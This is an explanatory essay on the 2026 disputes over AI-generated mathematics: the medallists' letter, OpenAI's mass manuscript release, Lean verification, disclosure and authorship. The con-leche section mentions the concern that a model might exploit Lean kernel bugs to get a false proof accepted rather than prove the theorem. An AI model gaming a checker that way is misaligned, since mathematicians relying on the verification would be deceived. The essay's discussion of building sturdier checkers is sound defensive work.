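The medallists end by claiming that the people in control of AI will largely determine whether it benefits mathematics or destroys it. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026) that there is "no actual argument for that proposition". He has some sympathy with the rest of the letter. He expects that fewer economists will learn to think in the ways he values once AI can give them the right answer, and he finds this disturbing. But he also expects enormous benefits for economics, most of which economists today can't foresee.

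Litt argues for the opposite view. He says the basic issue is the technology, whatever people think of the AI labs' behaviour. He thinks some mathematicians hope that the labs will lose interest in mathematics, that governments will break them up or that a financial bubble will burst. But existing systems can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so he considers it absurd to expect the present arrangements to survive. His case for reform depends only on the weaker premise that producing mathematical text has less and less to do with understanding it.

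Litt also advises against concentrating on whatever AI still does badly, such as building theories, asking questions and explaining results, because models improve much faster than universities change. Cohn's description of AI proofs as slop could be out of date in a year, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it. Litt would rather decide what is worth keeping regardless of what the models can do. His list includes learning seminars, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students knocking on a professor's door to talk about mathematics. He worries that much of what people have written, including some of his own work, is about saving journals and other institutions instead.

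In August Litt had described a future that everyone would like to avoid, the subject Sébastien Bubeck had invited him to speak about at an OpenAI summit. In the published talk, *The End of Mathematics* (2026), AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, yet mathematical progress stalls. Litt stressed that this was not a prediction. He later blamed the stall in the story on the design of mathematicians' own institutions, and thought it a plausible outcome if they don't adapt.

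Nestor Guillen also separates the technology from the companies, but he is much happier about the technology. He wrote most of *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) before the letter, so it is not a direct reply. He thinks mathematicians could take communal pride when a model produces an interesting new idea. He draws on an article by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who argue that large models should be seen mainly as a "cultural and social technology" rather than as intelligent agents, because they let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a model's solution to a famous problem shows how much mathematicians had already put into the literature. Guillen felt that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's blow-up for the Euler equations supported his view, because Buckmaster gave so much credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's ideas.

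Guillen shares the medallists' belief that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. He sees why many colleagues would regard an AI solution to a famous problem as a nightmare, and he deliberately sets aside jobs, journals and training. He is addressing how mathematicians should feel about a model's success, which is a different question from the medallists', so both could be right. But communal pride is little comfort to someone whose idea appears in a model's proof without their name. Mathematicians could share that pride more easily if the companies gave proper credit, so Guillen has reason to support the medallists' complaint about attribution.

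Mark Braverman of Princeton thinks that mathematicians have more power than any of this suggests. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, published on 4 December 2026, he objects to the usual question of what will happen to mathematics because it makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to ask what they want to make happen. Scott Aaronson, who hosted the essay on his blog, says its theme is people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting and worth doing.

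The medallists, Litt and Braverman disagree about who can do most, but each can point to important decisions. OpenAI decides whether to publish one result or hundreds on the same day. Universities decide whether a student needs a new theorem to graduate, and mathematicians decide which results to read and teach. However, a company can solve a problem the same afternoon it finds it on a mathematician's list of interesting questions, so choosing which questions are interesting doesn't protect the people who want to work on them.

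### How OpenAI responded

No AI company appears to have answered the letter point by point. Nguyen works for Google DeepMind, but his reply was a personal post.

OpenAI was already under pressure from mathematicians. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, says that the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after criticism from researchers there. The withdrawal came on 10 September, the day before the letter. In October, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that some early adopters of AI and some of its critics had found common ground over the event.

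The closest thing to a reply came on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company announced that it was working with an independent group of advisers on how to review and communicate its results. It also said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had by then solved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. According to OpenAI, its mathematicians had been discussing how best to inform others in the field and help them prepare.

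This change to how OpenAI planned to announce results partly met the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements, but it didn't affect which problems the company worked on. Although its advisers had asked for an end to such tests on private models, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by a private model on 6 October.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) responded the next day. Mathematicians had founded it the same week as the letter, though they had started planning it before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early signatory of the letter, told Howlett that people had felt for some time that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted". AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

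On 16 October OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematical research (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). The money may help some mathematicians, but the pledge doesn't commit the company to choosing problems differently. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

### Mathematicians and the risk to humanity

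The medallists described the trouble in mathematics as part of a wider problem for other professions and for society. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, about their worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

Ben Green explains the signatories' reasons in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). He thinks that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see how fast AI is developing and should say loudly that the speed is very worrying. People often dismiss warnings about AI risk as hype from AI companies or as an attempt to protect somebody's interests. Tao, also a Fellow, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. That restriction made it harder to dismiss the signatories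 as having a stake in the companies.

Mathematicians are well placed to judge how fast the models have improved. They can check a model's proofs without relying on the company, and they know how long their colleagues had worked on the same problems. Some also admitted that they had badly underestimated the models. Their expertise is much less useful for judging whether very capable AI threatens humanity, because that depends on whether people can keep control of such systems, which a mathematical proof can't show.

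In July, Jacob Tsimerman had acted on the same fear in a different way by deciding to join OpenAI's safety team. He didn't sign the medallists' letter. Gowers says his own attitude to mathematics is very similar to one Tsimerman had described on Twitter, so Tsimerman may have had similar reasons for not signing.

Tsimerman's move to OpenAI conflicts with the Association for Human Mathematics' advice to stop working with the company. An employee can study models months before the public sees them. But a Fields medallist adds to the company's prestige, and an employee who thinks it is moving too fast may not be able to slow it down. The Leiden working group had pointed out that mathematicians have little say in what these companies decide. Joining OpenAI might give Tsimerman more say, at least about safety, but it doesn't give the profession any control over which problems the company solves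 next.

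## October to December 2026: hundreds of AI manuscripts and the rules for checking, signing and publishing

On 6 October, less than four weeks after the medallists' letter, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that some researchers objected to being unable to use the model themselves.

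### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. At least one of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. A spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with any research manuscript. Terence Tao shared the Association for Human Mathematics' statement against the release.

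Seventeen corrections out of 722 is about 2%, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day. The withdrawals show how an error can spread when a model builds one paper on another.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that people can check only by reading. In June, First Proof's referees needed about one and a half expert-days per solution. At that rate, 400 manuscripts would take about 600 expert-days. The true figure is probably higher because First Proof chose questions with short proofs. Tao had predicted this backlog in July, and there had already been a smaller one in the study of 200 randomly chosen conjectures.

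### What a Lean check leaves for people to read

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, wrote in November that Lean code is valuable evidence that a paper is correct once somebody has done some tests. He disagreed with people who concluded from the withdrawals that every paper with Lean code must be correct, and with people who dismissed the code because Lean has had bugs and AI systems may cheat. Many of OpenAI's papers had not yet been through all the tests, though he had no reason to think any paper would fail.

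The first test is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. But a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file together could easily assume that the code verifies the paper.

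Errors in definitions can also go unnoticed. A perfect number equals the sum of all its divisors except itself, as 6 does (1 + 2 + 3), and mathematicians have looked for an odd one for centuries. Suppose a library mistakenly defines a perfect number as the sum of some of its smaller divisors. Then 945 qualifies, because its smaller divisors other than 9 and 21 add up to 945. Lean would accept a proof of "There is an odd perfect number", and the theorem would look right to anyone who didn't open the file containing the definition.

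Mathlib's definitions are fairly safe because experts have checked them, but many important theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement of the theorem uses an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, in which the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

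This is good evidence against definitions that leave out a real group. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for that kind of mistake.

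The next test is whether the code compiles, which means Lean can process all of it without an error. An ordinary computer can compile a short proof in a few minutes, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard tried to compile it on his own machine, isolated from his files in case the code did something harmful, and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. His need for such a machine conflicts with a core value the Leiden working group had listed, that anyone can check a proof without special equipment.

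AI's success at formal proofs has led some enthusiasts to call for formalizing all mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, like the goal but are deeply concerned about the hurry. They think a badly organized effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. This could happen with Tau Ceti if other projects build on its definitions before anyone has read them, because an error would then be much harder to remove. Palomar, the registry of formalized proofs that Tao mentioned in the summer, would help most if each entry named the people who had read the definitions.

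Formalization works better when an author does it for their own paper, because they know exactly what the theorem should say. Taylor uses AI to verify his own results in Lean and has published a post with instructions for any mathematician who has a subscription to a leading model. Buzzard introduced the post by saying that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

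In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people rushed to check it and turned to con-leche, a program Breitner had just finished.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's development, had started the project in July while on leave. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that a model asked for a difficult proof might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner has never seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. But the bugs were real, and de Moura published reports about them on 1 and 24 August.

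People could already recheck a proof with several kernels, but Breitner wanted a kernel that was proved never to accept a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude for a slightly different program, a version of an existing checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. For con-leche, a single proof covers every step the program can take. Everything con-leche accepts is true in a model made of ordinary mathematical sets, so it can't accept a contradiction.

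Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. People therefore used an AI-written program to check an AI-written proof, but they don't have to trust Claude on either, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. It also doesn't rule out a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the two versions check proofs in the same way. An error would now have to get past both. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

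The statement of the Riemann hypothesis caused much less worry than Axiom's list of groups, because Mathlib already had a version that several experts had examined after the scare about the zeta function's value at 1. When several kernels accept a proof of a short statement built on trusted definitions, very little doubt remains. The many theorems that assume the hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

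### People rewriting machine proofs

Theoretical computer science has good examples of what people can add to a proof from a model. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A program can find out in about n² steps, and under the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could reduce the exponent to any fixed number below 2. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard too. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published on 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

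An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that she and Alman simplified it and strengthened the result. The new method is useless in practice because, ignoring constant factors, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the method halved the number of steps. But any exponent below 2 refutes the hypothesis, so the arguments that relied on it no longer work. The paper easily passes Tao's test for publication, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams know the subject well enough to give an expert talk on the proof.

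Outside researchers went further with another of the autumn's results and re-proved it. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that outsiders have since re-proved this result. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

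A second proof protects against error better than a second reading, because a reader can accept the same false step the author did. A second proof can also show which parts of the original argument were necessary.

The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A standard shortcut from linear algebra finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Since the late 1970s, researchers had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs confirm this by showing that the number of additions and multiplications needed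 to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

Both proofs came with versions in Lean. Scott Aaronson titled his post on the news *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In *VP ≠ VNP* (late November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Fortnow was judging the importance of the theorem, which specialists had agreed on long before anyone could prove it. They will need longer to find out how much the proofs can teach them.

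### The race for high-rank curves

Quanta Magazine published a more sceptical assessment of AI on 19 November, based on a search for unusual elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists want to know which points on these curves have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more lines through known points produces infinitely many others. All of them come from one starting point, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

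High ranks are very rare. One standard catalogue lists hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and 18 years later he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. These figures are lower bounds because finding 29 independent points doesn't rule out a thirtieth.

In June David Renshaw of the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics set up a public leaderboard for the search for high-rank curves. In August Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 from an anonymous account. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. People have since used AI to find thousands more curves with ranks of at least 30 or 31. Of the roughly 10¹⁹ curves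 searched, three have a rank of at least 32.

All the new curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, in which searchers slice a suitable surface to get promising curves. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb said that AI was now "a real participant in the search" but that a human had constructed the crucial geometric object two decades earlier. The main theoretical question is whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, and more searching can't settle it. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks that it needs a new idea. After the first announcements, Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected new records every week, which would have been a sign that someone had a secret general method, but they never came.

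Quanta presented this as evidence of AI's current limits. It fits the view Timothy Gowers expressed in August, that models do best when they can try many things quickly, though November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit that view. Combes also pointed out that no human seems to have the missing idea either, so the race doesn't show that people are better at finding one.

The race also gave amateurs a useful role. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer at Samsung who does number theory in his spare time, became one of the leading searchers. He helped find two of the record curves and discovered several new surfaces as productive as Elkies's. Anyone with the right software can check a claimed record quickly by confirming that the points lie on the curve and are independent. By contrast, an expert has to spend days checking a long AI-written proof that comes without Lean code, even if the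 amateur who sent it is just as talented.

### How many papers disclose AI

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* tracked acknowledgements of AI on arXiv for Epoch AI and found a steep rise over four months. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University checked a smaller sample by hand, opening all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September. In late November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* put the share of papers acknowledging AI at about half.

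| Period in 2026 | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| April | arXiv mathematics preprints | 4% |
| August | arXiv mathematics preprints | 25% |
| 14–18 September | 152 papers in two fields | 40% |
| Late November | New mathematics papers | About half |

The counts used different methods, so the exact increases from August onwards aren't reliable. Part of the rise may also come from authors becoming more willing to disclose what they were already doing. Disclosures covered very different kinds of use. In August, only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In De Bie's sample, 53 papers reported using AI for the mathematics, eight reported using it only for things like language or figures, and six reported no AI use. The other 85 had no statement, so the true level of use was probably higher.

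De Bie then wrote to the authors individually, asking those without a statement to add one. He received 33 replies, some of which AI had written. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the model they had used. One said AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

He recommends that a statement name the model, the theorems or sections it worked on, and whether it explored ideas, wrote proofs or reviewed them. The word "proofreading" is too vague, because it could mean checking the grammar of a proof or checking the mathematics. He also wants authors to disclose money from AI companies and early access to their models. Authors who used no AI should say so too, since readers can no longer assume it.

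### A flood of submissions at SODA

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) gives a referee's view of what happens without good rules. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the committee for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The submission deadline coincided with the release of GPT-5.6, and the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were of low quality and relied heavily on AI.

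If a conference expects 100 papers and gets 150, a third of the pile is unexpected. Kretschmer's 12 papers were 29% of his pile, so AI could account for nearly all of the increase, though one reviewer's pile is a small sample. He could reject half of the 12 almost immediately, but the rest took more work. One of those received positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages, but its later proofs had no substance. SODA's committee doesn't have to read past the first ten pages of a paper, which was a reasonable way to save time when a good opening was evidence of a good paper.

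The people who submitted another paper admitted that a language model had written all of it and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their model further. The referees were unpaid, and nobody had asked for their consent.

SODA required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer considers the rule almost useless because it was vague and full of loopholes. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and most who followed it gave too little detail to help a referee. He argues that conferences and journals urgently need to require detailed disclosure, though he doesn't expect this to solve every problem. If the experts had been told clearly that a model wrote the later proofs, they would at least have known to read past page ten.

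### Four sets of rules

Mathematicians have several rules to follow, some stricter than others. In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors should report significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their subject, and should not list it as an author. The reporting rule was hard to apply in mathematics, where papers don't usually have a methods section. De Bie's sample suggests that most authors thought it didn't require them to say anything, though an arXiv editor promised him they would look into the matter.

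The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks for much more, recommending a separate section on tools in every paper. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, but neither can make a journal adopt the recommendation. SODA, which the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) runs jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery, could reject papers that broke its rule, but seldom did.

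The publisher Springer may have the most effect. It told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie sits that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Authors would have to comply, whereas they can ignore a recommendation without penalty. But a single vague sentence would probably be enough unless editors ask for the kind of detail that De Bie and Kretschmer want.

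### Who signs a proof by a model

In November, Quanta described three practices for naming authors. The Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for people, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

The best argument for human authors is that nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible for its work. Pennock (2026) makes this argument in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, and says that the people who use such a system must supervise it, disclose accurately what it did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. His article is about science in general, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper is a good example of what he describes. They understood the proof well enough to improve it, and they said openly that it had come from a model.

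Signing as a company makes sense when nobody at the company understands the proof. OpenAI's team for the Navier–Stokes problem had no research-level expertise in fluids, so an employee's name on the proof would have wrongly suggested that the employee understood it. A company can also correct its papers, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. It had also accepted responsibility for its August results. Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI was now fully taking part in high-level research, "so they should be held to the same academic standards that we are". But a company that posts 722 manuscripts and withdraws three has much less to lose than a mathematician who posts a false theorem and damages their reputation with the colleagues who will later judge their work.

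Listing Claude as an author is honest about where the ideas came from. It keeps someone who typed one prompt from appearing to have solved a famous problem, which helps hiring committees that still judge people by their theorems. But Anthropic or the person who used the model still has to answer for any errors. Claude is also a brand name, so every citation of the paper advertises the product.

Human authorship with full disclosure comes closest to giving readers everything they need, both an expert to question and an honest account of who had the idea. But it takes a lot of work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are leading specialists who rewrote a proof in their own field. OpenAI would have needed people like them for hundreds of manuscripts in dozens of fields, and many of those people were being urged not to work with the company.
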